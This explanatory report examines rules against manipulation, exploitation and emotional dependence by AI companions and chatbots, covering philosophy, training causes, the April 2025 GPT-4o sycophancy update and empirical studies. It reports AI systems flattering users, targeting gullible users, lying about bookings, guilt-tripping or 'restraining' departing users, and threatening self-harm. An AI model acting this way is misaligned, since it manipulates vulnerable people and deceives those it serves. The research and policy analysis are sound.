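# Rules against dependency, exploitation and manipulation by AI companions and agents, set before wide use

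## What are dependency, exploitation and manipulation by AI, and why make rules early?

An AI companion is an AI system designed or used for an ongoing personal or emotional relationship. Lawmakers in the United States, the European Union, China and Australia have passed or debated rules that affect such systems, because companions can make people dependent, take advantage of their weaknesses and influence them in ways they would reject. The same concerns apply to general-purpose chatbots, which some people also use for company or emotional support, and to AI agents, which take actions for a person, such as buying, booking or negotiating.

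### The products and their users

Users of Replika, a typical companion, set up a character and chat with it as a friend or partner, often for months. Pataranutaporn and Mahari write in *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'* that Replika grew out of an attempt to resurrect a dead best friend and has millions of users. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the general-purpose chatbot most people have encountered. Operator, an early consumer agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, used a web browser on the user's behalf and could fill in forms or order groceries. All three run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce humanlike replies.

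A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT is, for practical purposes, a companion to someone who tells it about their divorce every night. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, concludes that policy gains little by separating general-purpose chatbots from companions, since the risks come from technology and design features that they share.

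The best usage figures are American. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Forty-nine percent used chatbots, and about a quarter of all adults did so daily. Forty-four percent used ChatGPT, while about a tenth or fewer used Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. Emotional uses are much rarer than searching or work. In Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 10% of adults say they turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. JCOTS gives 14% for the two together, apparently by adding them, which would count people who do both twice. Four percent of American adults is more than ten million people, but the question covered all chatbots, so it does not show how many of them use a dedicated companion app.

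Teenagers use chatbots more than adults do. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% of US teens have gotten emotional support from a chatbot. The survey of 1,458 teens aged 13 to 17, conducted in the fall of 2025, also found that 64% used chatbots, about three in ten used them daily, and 16% used them for casual chat (Courthouse News). Parents underestimate how many teens use chatbots, with only 51% saying that their own teen did (CBS News, *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*).

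### Manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers reasons the person can weigh, and from coercion, which leaves the person only one acceptable option. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how they decide. On this definition, manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion because the person is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it.

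Suppose a provider, the company that offers a companion to users, learns from its data that a woman buys add-ons late at night after talking about her former husband. If the provider then has the companion bring him up shortly before each offer, and she believes the purchases are her own whims, the provider is manipulating her. If the companion tells her that a yearly plan costs less than twelve monthly payments, that is persuasion, even though the provider profits in both cases. Susser and colleagues wrote mainly about advertisers and political campaigns that infer people's weaknesses from their online traces, but users of companions type theirs into the conversation.

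Guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden, because people generally notice them and often give in anyway. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of users' own accounts, includes a woman whose companion constantly and openly asked her to reassure him of her love. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) counts guilt trips, nagging and emotional blackmail among the tactics that people ordinarily call manipulation. It finds that theories based on bypassed reason, trickery or pressure each leave out some of these tactics or include too much. Susser and colleagues anticipate the objection and suspect that an open guilt trip is usually a covert one that failed to stay hidden. This seems strained, because guilt trips can work perfectly well in the open.

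Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, offers a different test, which he calls careless influence. A manipulator chooses a method because it will produce the wanted behaviour, without caring whether it shows the target any reason to behave that way. The test covers open guilt trips. It also suits AI systems better in one respect, because a model whose training rewarded long conversations may produce guilt trips that no engineer planned. A rule that required a deliberate, concealed scheme could therefore be very hard to apply. It is easier to show that a provider chose whatever kept people talking and did not care how it worked.

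But careless influence is a broad category, and a law could not ban all of it. Klenk accepts that parents manipulate small children in this sense, often permissibly, and he leaves open whether such manipulation is wrong. A workable compromise is to define manipulation as influence that works by bypassing or subverting a person's own judgment, whether or not the person notices. "Subverting" is still vague in some cases. For example, a graphic warning about smoking works through fear and may add no new information, yet few people would call it manipulative.

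If manipulation is by definition hidden, then exposing it ends it, and the natural remedy is to inform users. Klenk considers this a defect of the hidden-influence view, because it steers policy toward educating the public when the problem is the manipulator's conduct. One of his examples is a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she nears thirty. She knows exactly how the targeting works, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

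### Exploitation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as unfair. A chess player who exploits a weakness in the opponent's defence does nothing wrong. With AI products, the weakness is more likely to be youth, grief, loneliness or illness.

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in a town close to famine than in a town with normal supplies, because the higher price was the market price there. But he thought it unfair to charge the captain of a ship in distress, say, 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sold for 100, because the captain would have to pay. By this standard, a posted monthly fee for an AI companion is ordinary trade, but a provider that raises the fee for a user who has just told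 the companion that her mother died is exploiting her distress.

Exploitation can leave both sides better off than before, as when the captain gets an anchor. Most philosophers hold that it can still be wrong because the terms are unfair, so a provider cannot answer a charge of exploitation just by pointing to satisfied customers.

Locke's test does not account for the fact that a provider of AI companions can help create the need it then serves. His captain was already in trouble when the merchant came along. A company might encourage lonely users to confide in a character for some months, then charge everybody the same published fee to keep its conversation memory, meaning the reuse of what they said in earlier sessions. If this is exploitation, it is because of how the need arose, which a rule about prices would not address.

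### Emotional dependence

Attachment is normal and mostly does people good. *AI in Psychotherapy* follows the psychologist John Bowlby in defining it as an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness to another, feels distress at separation, feels safe in the other's presence and uses the other as a secure base from which to explore. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that all the established markers of attachment appear in people's use of AI companions, and that companions also engage the caregiving system, the responses that make people look after someone who seems to need them. This would help explain why people can respond so strongly when software asks them for reassurance.

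*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* distinguishes affection for a system, which can make people want to come back to it, from dependence, which concerns how heavily a person relies on it to manage distress and whether the person keeps control over the contact. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, sets criteria for attachment that exclude gratitude, telling the system about trauma, and relying on it for tasks.

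Emotional dependence is reliance on an AI system that is both hard for a person to reduce and harmful to their wellbeing, relationships or ability to cope. A widower who would hate to lose his evening chat, but who sleeps well and sees his friends, is attached but not dependent. Dependence would describe a student who has tried several times to cut down, lies awake when the app is offline and has stopped answering friends. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* sets a similar threshold, the point where adapting the bond repeatedly becomes difficult and has consequences for the person's life. The paper presents this threshold as a hypothesis to test, and it is not based on an established diagnosis.

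Researchers do not yet measure dependence uniformly. The questionnaire in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* has 22 items, which range from feeling "uneasy or insecure without the help of AI" to delegating almost all of one's academic work. The latter may be a bad habit, but it has little to do with emotion. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* finds the same mixture in other scales. Some may confuse emotional with functional dependence, while others record strong attachment without any sign of dependence. A reported share of users who are "dependent on AI" can therefore mean different things in different studies.

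Some cases are hard to classify under any of the three definitions. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* recalled that when her parents did not support her going to a concert, her companion told her they might not understand how precious that kind of emotional fulfilment was to her. A good friend could say the same, and it might be true. The remark could also help teach her that the companion understands her but her family does not. To judge it, one would want to know whether the companion ever encouraged her to talk to her parents, how often it made such remarks, and whether the provider had tuned it toward replies that keep users attached.

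### The timing problem

Uncertainty of this sort is a reason to wait, but waiting makes a technology harder to control. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

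JCOTS sees social media as a warning. Policy lagged behind the platforms' growth, voluntary commitments by companies did little, and a lack of public data delayed intervention. Companies and investors defend any established product, but AI companions may also be hard to change because users have bonded with them, and a technically comparable replacement may not feel like the same companion. A regulator who orders a change to a popular companion may therefore hurt the people the order is meant to protect.

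The dilemma is real but not absolute. *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares several decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that a new technology often carries familiar risks, which regulators can deal with early. A novel factory, for example, may emit a known pollutant. Control has proved harder where the risk depends on how people respond to the technology. Companions seem to pose both kinds of risk. Guilt-tripping, flattery and pricing that exploits distress are old tactics that can be recognised in a chatbot without ten years of data. The effects of daily companionship from the age of thirteen are a new question that will take years to answer fully. This suggests acting early on the known tactics and keeping other decisions open to correction, which is close to what Collingridge advised. The remedies Genus and Stirling attribute to him include keeping options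 open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error and managing entrenchment.

Companions and chatbots are already in wide use. The 16 American states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026 were regulating products that half the country's adults already used. Rules can now come before wide use only for what has yet to spread. That includes new features, such as longer conversation memory or messages that a companion sends unprompted, and new products built on them. It also includes new markets, such as older people, since only 23% of Americans aged 65 and over use chatbots, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Finally, it includes agents that spend money or negotiate for ordinary consumers, where habits and business models are still forming.

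### Four kinds of rule

An AI companion might respond to "good night" by acting hurt, so that the user stays another half hour. A lawmaker who wants to stop this has four main tools.

A listed-practice ban names the features or outputs it forbids, such as a companion expressing distress when a user tries to leave. Providers know what they must remove and inspectors know what to look for, but a provider can switch to a tactic that isn't on the list.

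An effect-based standard forbids anything that causes, or is likely to cause, a stated result, such as emotional dependence or significant harm. It covers tactics that its drafters didn't foresee, but someone has to prove the effect and its cause using the unsettled measures described above.

Under a required safeguard, the companion may talk to users in the same way as before, but the provider must add some protection. Examples include a reminder that the user is talking to software, a procedure for users who mention suicide, and age assurance (any method of estimating or verifying whether a user is a minor).

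The last of the four tools, pre-deployment assessment, requires the provider to finish examining a product's risks before releasing it or changing it substantially. A stricter version also requires a regulator's approval before release. This tool addresses Collingridge's dilemma most directly, because the provider must examine the risks while the product is still easy to change. But dependence may take months to develop, and a test before launch may last only weeks.

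## How do AI systems come to foster dependence or manipulate?

A chatbot can flatter people or make them feel guilty even though nobody scripted it to. The behaviour often begins in training, and the product's features and the provider's business model can then reinforce it. Rules can address each of these causes.

### Training for approval

To build a chatbot, developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it on examples of good replies. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Much of the scoring has traditionally come from a reward model, a second program trained to predict which of two replies people would prefer.

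If people prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly. This is the usual explanation of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) sets out the mathematics for an idealised case, in which training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Here r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation.

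Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its replies, and endorsements earn one point more than corrections. With β = 1, endorsements rise to about 40% of replies, and with β = 2 to about 65%. If corrections earn the extra point instead, endorsements fall to about 8% at β = 1. Human feedback can therefore reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on which kind of reply earns more reward.

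To test whether reward models favour agreement or correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others. The researchers also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, since someone who holds a mistaken belief is unlikely to mark down a reply that agrees with it. They did not test this, but thumbs-up buttons do collect ratings from the person who asked.

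Approval is only part of the explanation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. Every base model was already swayed by a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, and more so if the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Base models mostly kept their answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." All the later versions changed their answers more often, including those trained only on example replies and not yet on preferences. A ban on training with approval ratings would probably reduce sycophancy but not end it. The tests used multiple-choice questions and fairly small models, so the results may not apply to flattery in long personal conversations.

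### From flattery to targeted manipulation

User ratings are free, which makes them a tempting substitute for paid raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated what could happen if a provider trained a model directly on these ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had been through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. After each round of conversations, the researchers adjusted the model toward the replies that had earned a thumbs up.

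In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that failed, and users rated it poorly if it admitted this. The other two settings covered advice on risky decisions and political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use, claimed to have made bookings it had not made, left out the dangers of what users were considering, and agreed with extreme political views.

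Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding such encouragement. Background notes described these users as gullible or overdependent, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2% while giving everyone else proper advice. It still learned to do this when the notes did not describe anyone as gullible.

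The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. Safety examples barely reduced the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, though they improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying and began to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

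The users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance that some of them would reward harm. The experiment therefore shows what such feedback can teach a model, but not how many real people give it. *Who's in Charge?* provides some evidence from real users. Among conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions had above-average thumbs-up rates. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some users may have wanted to defer to the chatbot. But a provider that trained on these ratings without correcting for them would be rewarding conversations with the potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions.

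### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

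When OpenAI tested the update, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's launch checks tested for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' response. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began a full withdrawal on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

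*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details missing from the company's account. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that the update had stood out in trials partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that the update was too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI replaced it with a version from March, even though that version was one of the last couple of updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. The March version had gains in maths, science and coding that OpenAI did not want to lose.

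Thumbs-up ratings may have been only part of the cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker claimed to have extracted hidden instructions telling the model to "match the user's vibe". The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* describes a broader practice of training GPT-4o on users' choices between two replies, which ChatGPT showed side by side millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning.

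OpenAI said afterwards that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch. The second promise is easier to check. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a single click, but someone dependent on a chatbot may also report being satisfied and will keep using it.

### What the design adds

Companions add features that encourage a bond. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework linking causes, such as commercial incentives or training data full of jealous characters, to a companion's traits and the harms that may follow. It examines four traits in detail: relationships with no natural end, the risk that the provider discontinues the companion, anxious and possessive behaviour, and a tendency to make users protective of it. The links are hypotheses for others to test, and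 some of the illustrations come from science fiction.

Their definition of harm is useful for rule-makers because it compares the user's situation both with having no companion and with having a more responsibly designed one. A companion that comforts a lonely man might leave him better off than having none, yet still harm him if it acts hurt whenever he mentions a date and a more responsible design would wish him luck.

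A persona gives users a specific character to become attached to. The designers of XiaoIce, a popular companion, wanted it to be always reliable, sympathetic and affectionate. Knox and colleagues distinguish such constant warmth from sycophancy, since a companion can stay friendly while correcting a mistake. But they suspect that constant warmth may make people less tolerant of friction with other humans. Users also choose personas that a cautious designer would avoid, such as "possessive boyfriend", a character that Character.AI has hosted. Banning it would frustrate people who want it, including some who wish they didn't, like a smoker who asks for a cigarette while trying to quit.

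Simulated feeling makes it harder for a considerate person to leave. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who stopped chatting for about a day after realising that the companion's existence seemed to depend on their conversations. The user did not plan to give it up, but worried about what would become of it one day. In an experiment that the paper cites, people were more likely to leave a small robot switched on if it objected to being turned off. They had spent little time with the robot, so the pull of a companion after a year of daily conversations could be considerably stronger.

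Conversation memory lets a companion ask how yesterday's job interview went, but it can also give the companion material for manipulating the user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system that learns a person's emotional vulnerabilities could tailor its appeals to those vulnerabilities and gradually shift the person's preferences in commercially valuable directions. OpenAI reported that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

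Unlike a human friend, an AI companion is available at any hour, so a conversation ends only when the user ends it. The relationship doesn't have to end either. Knox and colleagues suggest designing companions that become less demanding over time or reach the end of a story. They point to the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet of the 1990s. Some Tamagotchis died of neglect, which upset the children who owned them, while others grew up, found a partner and moved out.

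Unprompted messages reach people who have chosen not to open the app. In *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, Claypool (2026) gives the example of a companion that writes "I miss you" after the user has been away for a while. That user may be trying to cut down. But a reminder to take medicine is also unprompted, so a rule would have to depend on a message's content and purpose as well as on who started the conversation.

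### What the business rewards

A provider that charges a flat monthly fee gains from each month a user stays subscribed, and emotional attachment is a strong reason to stay. The provider does not gain directly from longer chats, because a subscriber who chats for four hours a day pays the same as one who chats for ten minutes and costs more to serve.

Charging extra for intimacy ties a provider's revenue more closely to users' attachment, so the provider can earn the most from the people who would find it hardest to leave. A former OpenAI employee told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Claypool cites a business school case study reporting that Replika's internal research found heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as trauma, terminal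 illness or divorce.

Social networks keep users partly because their friends are there. Chatbots mostly lack this advantage, but Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, argues that users' attachment to the chatbot can take its place. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, attached users protested, and within days the company brought the old model back for paying customers. Replika removed erotic roleplay and later restored it for some users. These reversals can be read as exploitation of dependent customers or as kindness to grieving ones, but the companies earn the same revenue in both cases.

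Advertising rewards longer and more personal conversations, because advertisers pay for attention and for knowledge of the customer. OpenAI postponed its advertising plans in late 2025 to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). In January 2026 it announced advertisements for the free version of ChatGPT, promising to label them clearly and keep them separate from the chatbot's answers. Claypool reports that Snap and Meta have also announced plans to use chat data for purposes such as targeted advertising.

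Goutbeek doubts that such promises will last, since Facebook's early assurances about user control weakened as its advertising business grew. This is a forecast based on incentives. Separating advertisements from answers would prevent the crudest abuse, in which a companion recommends a sponsor's product as a friend would, but companies would still have an incentive to keep people talking and confiding.

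Competition can have a similar effect without any advertisements. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and that a memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Competition can also discourage some flattery, as when vocal users ridiculed the April update within hours, but it is less likely to discourage flattery that users enjoy and do not notice.

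### Manipulation that nobody intended

Some manipulation is deliberate, as when a provider writes a persona to plead with departing users so that they stay. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, however, the model singled out gullible people without being told to. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that manipulation can emerge from design choices and reinforcement learning even if the model intends nothing. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a newspaper columnist that he was not happily married and was in love with it, which Microsoft presumably did not intend. Knox and colleagues suggest that models could pick up this kind of jealousy from fiction and online forums in their training data.

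A rule that requires proof of intent would miss these cases, because the staff may only have wanted a popular product. Reading the model's reasoning would not prove intent. When Williams and colleagues gave a model a private scratchpad, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and such notes may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

Some harm falls between deliberate manipulation and pure accident because the provider does not want it but can foresee it. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." A rule could apply if the provider knew, or should have known, that its reward signals or features were likely to lead to manipulation. This standard is close to Klenk's idea of careless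 influence. The evidence would be trial results, testers' warnings and launch decisions.

Providers can fairly object that language models are unpredictable and that one bad reply among millions does not prove carelessness. That objection is much weaker when a pattern appears in the provider's own trials. The words "should have known" also matter because a rule that punished only actual knowledge would favour providers that avoid looking for problems. In April 2025, OpenAI could truthfully say that none of its launch tests had measured sycophancy.

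## What does the evidence show about the effects on people?

The strongest evidence that AI companions manipulate people comes from the companions' replies when a user says goodbye. Effects over weeks and months are harder to establish. Companions can comfort lonely people, and trials lasting a few weeks have mostly found small average harms or none. The more worrying long-term findings come largely from surveys, in which cause is hard to separate from effect.

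### Replies to a goodbye

Some people say goodbye before they close a companion app, which gives the app a chance to respond before they leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) counted farewells in three sets of chat logs for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper. Between 11% and 23% of conversations contained one, and the share passed 50% among the most engaged users.

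The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a standard goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the 1,000 replies were manipulative: 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.AI and 13.5% at Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It focuses on wellness, belongs to a public benefit corporation and, unlike the others, sold no premium add-ons. Any of these differences might explain the result, but it shows that a companion app can respond to a goodbye without manipulating the user.

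No real users took part in the audit, although the paper's abstract describes these farewells as real. Each chat was short and started fresh, so the audit does not show what a companion writes to someone who has used it for a year. Some of the possessive replies may come from the characters' personas, since the researchers picked popular characters at random on three of the apps and users create many of Character.AI's characters.

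De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. Participants then had to say goodbye, and Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | What the companion does | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average stay after the goodbye |
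|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | Wishes the user a peaceful day | – | 16 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | Hints that it has one more thing to say | 15.5% | 98 seconds |
| Restraint | Describes grabbing the user by the arm | 13.4% | 63 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer before the user goes | 19.8% | 55 seconds |
| Premature exit | Complains that the user is leaving already | 34.2% | 43 seconds |
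| Emotional neglect | Pleads that it exists only for the user | 21.1% | 42 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3.2% | Not tested |

Some replies used more than one tactic, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

In the paper's headline result, manipulative farewells increased engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large partly because people who received the neutral farewell wrote very little afterward, averaging 0.23 messages, compared with 3.6 for the most effective tactic. That tactic extended conversations by a little over 80 seconds.

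Participants rated their enjoyment, guilt, curiosity and anger. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. Anger led people to write more messages, often to object, but didn't keep them much longer. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra engagement. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, even when the companion had just described grabbing their arm.

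The participants were new to Jessie, and they said goodbye because the study told them to. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about people who have talked to the same companion every night for a year and want to go to bed. They might feel guilty, as these participants did not, or they might have learned to ignore the pleading. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply was equally effective after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, though that range is narrow.

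In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a user's goodbye and one of the app's replies. They judged every tactic more manipulative than a neutral answer. Replies that pleaded or tried to restrain the user also made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply had neither effect, even though it had kept people longest. Competition may therefore discourage the cruder tactics but not the most effective one.

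### What users describe

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes such tactics in established relationships, based on interviews with 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. When one woman tried to break up with a possessive companion, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it was not a real person, but she was scared enough to be reluctant to try another AI relationship. Another woman's companion would block her during arguments. She used up her free messages winning him back and then had to pay for more.

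The interviews cannot establish whether the second case was a deliberate sales technique. The first companion was a user-made character based on a mentally ill figure in a book, so the threat may have come from the persona. Six of the 16 participants had their relationship with a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, which suggests the problem is not confined to companion apps.

The participants also described benefits. An autistic man felt that his companion understood his family troubles and considered the $40 he paid worth it for his mental health. A woman travelling alone sent her companion a photograph and stopped feeling lonely when it claimed to know the area, even though she knew the claim was made up.

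The study cannot show how common any of this is, because it covered only sixteen volunteers, some of whom had already posted about their relationships online. It is more useful for finding practices that an audit of short chats would miss, such as charging for reconciliation.

### Relief from loneliness

The main evidence that companions help also comes from De Freitas and colleagues. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. In part of that research, 314 people talked to a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes a day over a week. The researchers attribute the relief to feeling heard, which is a plausible benefit for someone with nobody to call at night.

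A longer trial was less encouraging. Guingrich and Graziano, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared daily companion chats with word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 183 people took part for 21 days, and the companion had no overall effect on their loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This weakens the claim that companions are inherently addictive, though people assigned to a chatbot may be less susceptible than people who seek one out.

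Both results can be true, because a conversation may make someone feel better that evening without changing how lonely they are a month later. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports on a study in which users' mental health improved but their real-world relationships suffered.

### Month-long trials

The largest trials varied how a chatbot behaved. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal workings of an open model to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and encouraged a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered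 questions a month later.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Users of the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. Both effects were strongest for a moderately warm model and weaker for the warmest one, which people seem to have found excessive. Typical models released in 2025 were a little less warm than the version with the greatest effect.

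Kirk and colleagues compare this to the way people can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less. About 23% of participants showed that pattern. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, roughly one more person showed it. When warmth was combined with emotional topics, it was one more for every 11. These numbers describe trends in ratings over four weeks. They do not show that anyone had trouble cutting down or came to harm, which emotional dependence requires.

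After a month, the model's warmth had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. People who discussed emotional topics ended up in very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Letting the model remember earlier chats mostly made no difference either. The trial therefore offers little support for restricting conversation memory on the grounds that it creates attachment, although memories that accumulate over years could matter more.

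Fang and colleagues (2025) ran another four-week trial, in collaboration with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that among those who had discussed personal matters, preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3% and preference for talking to an AI rose by 11.6%. Among those free to discuss anything, preference for a human fell by 5.4% and preference for an AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences barely changed among people assigned to impersonal topics.

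Shi and colleagues argue that many people unintentionally get emotional support from a chatbot while using it for something else, such as writing a tense email to a colleague, and that a good experience makes them more likely to return to the AI next time. The trial supports the second claim better than the first, because the researchers told one group to talk about personal matters. The trial also measured stated preferences, and someone who now favours ChatGPT for a minor worry might still call her sister about a serious one. The word "dependence" in the paper's title is therefore stronger than these results support.

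Flattery from chatbots may make human company seem worse by comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal dilemmas over three weeks. People with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those with the neutral one, but they spent no less time with others. Their lower satisfaction seemed to arise because the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did.

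A fifth of a point is a small change for one person, but it could matter if hundreds of millions of people experience it. The researchers also chose dilemmas about things like refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support was likely to do harm, so ordinary use might have a weaker effect. The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties, which casts doubt on the common assumption that only isolated users are at risk.

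### Giving up AI for two weeks

Most trials ask people to use a chatbot, but in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid regular ChatGPT users to stop. They randomly assigned 625 Americans to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block the main services. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so this was not a study of AI companions.

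The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Members of the two-week group also saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the trial, but general wellbeing and mood did not change measurably. Some participants said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as a recipe. A chatbot may therefore displace human contact without pretending to be a friend, and a ban on emotional manipulation would not prevent this.

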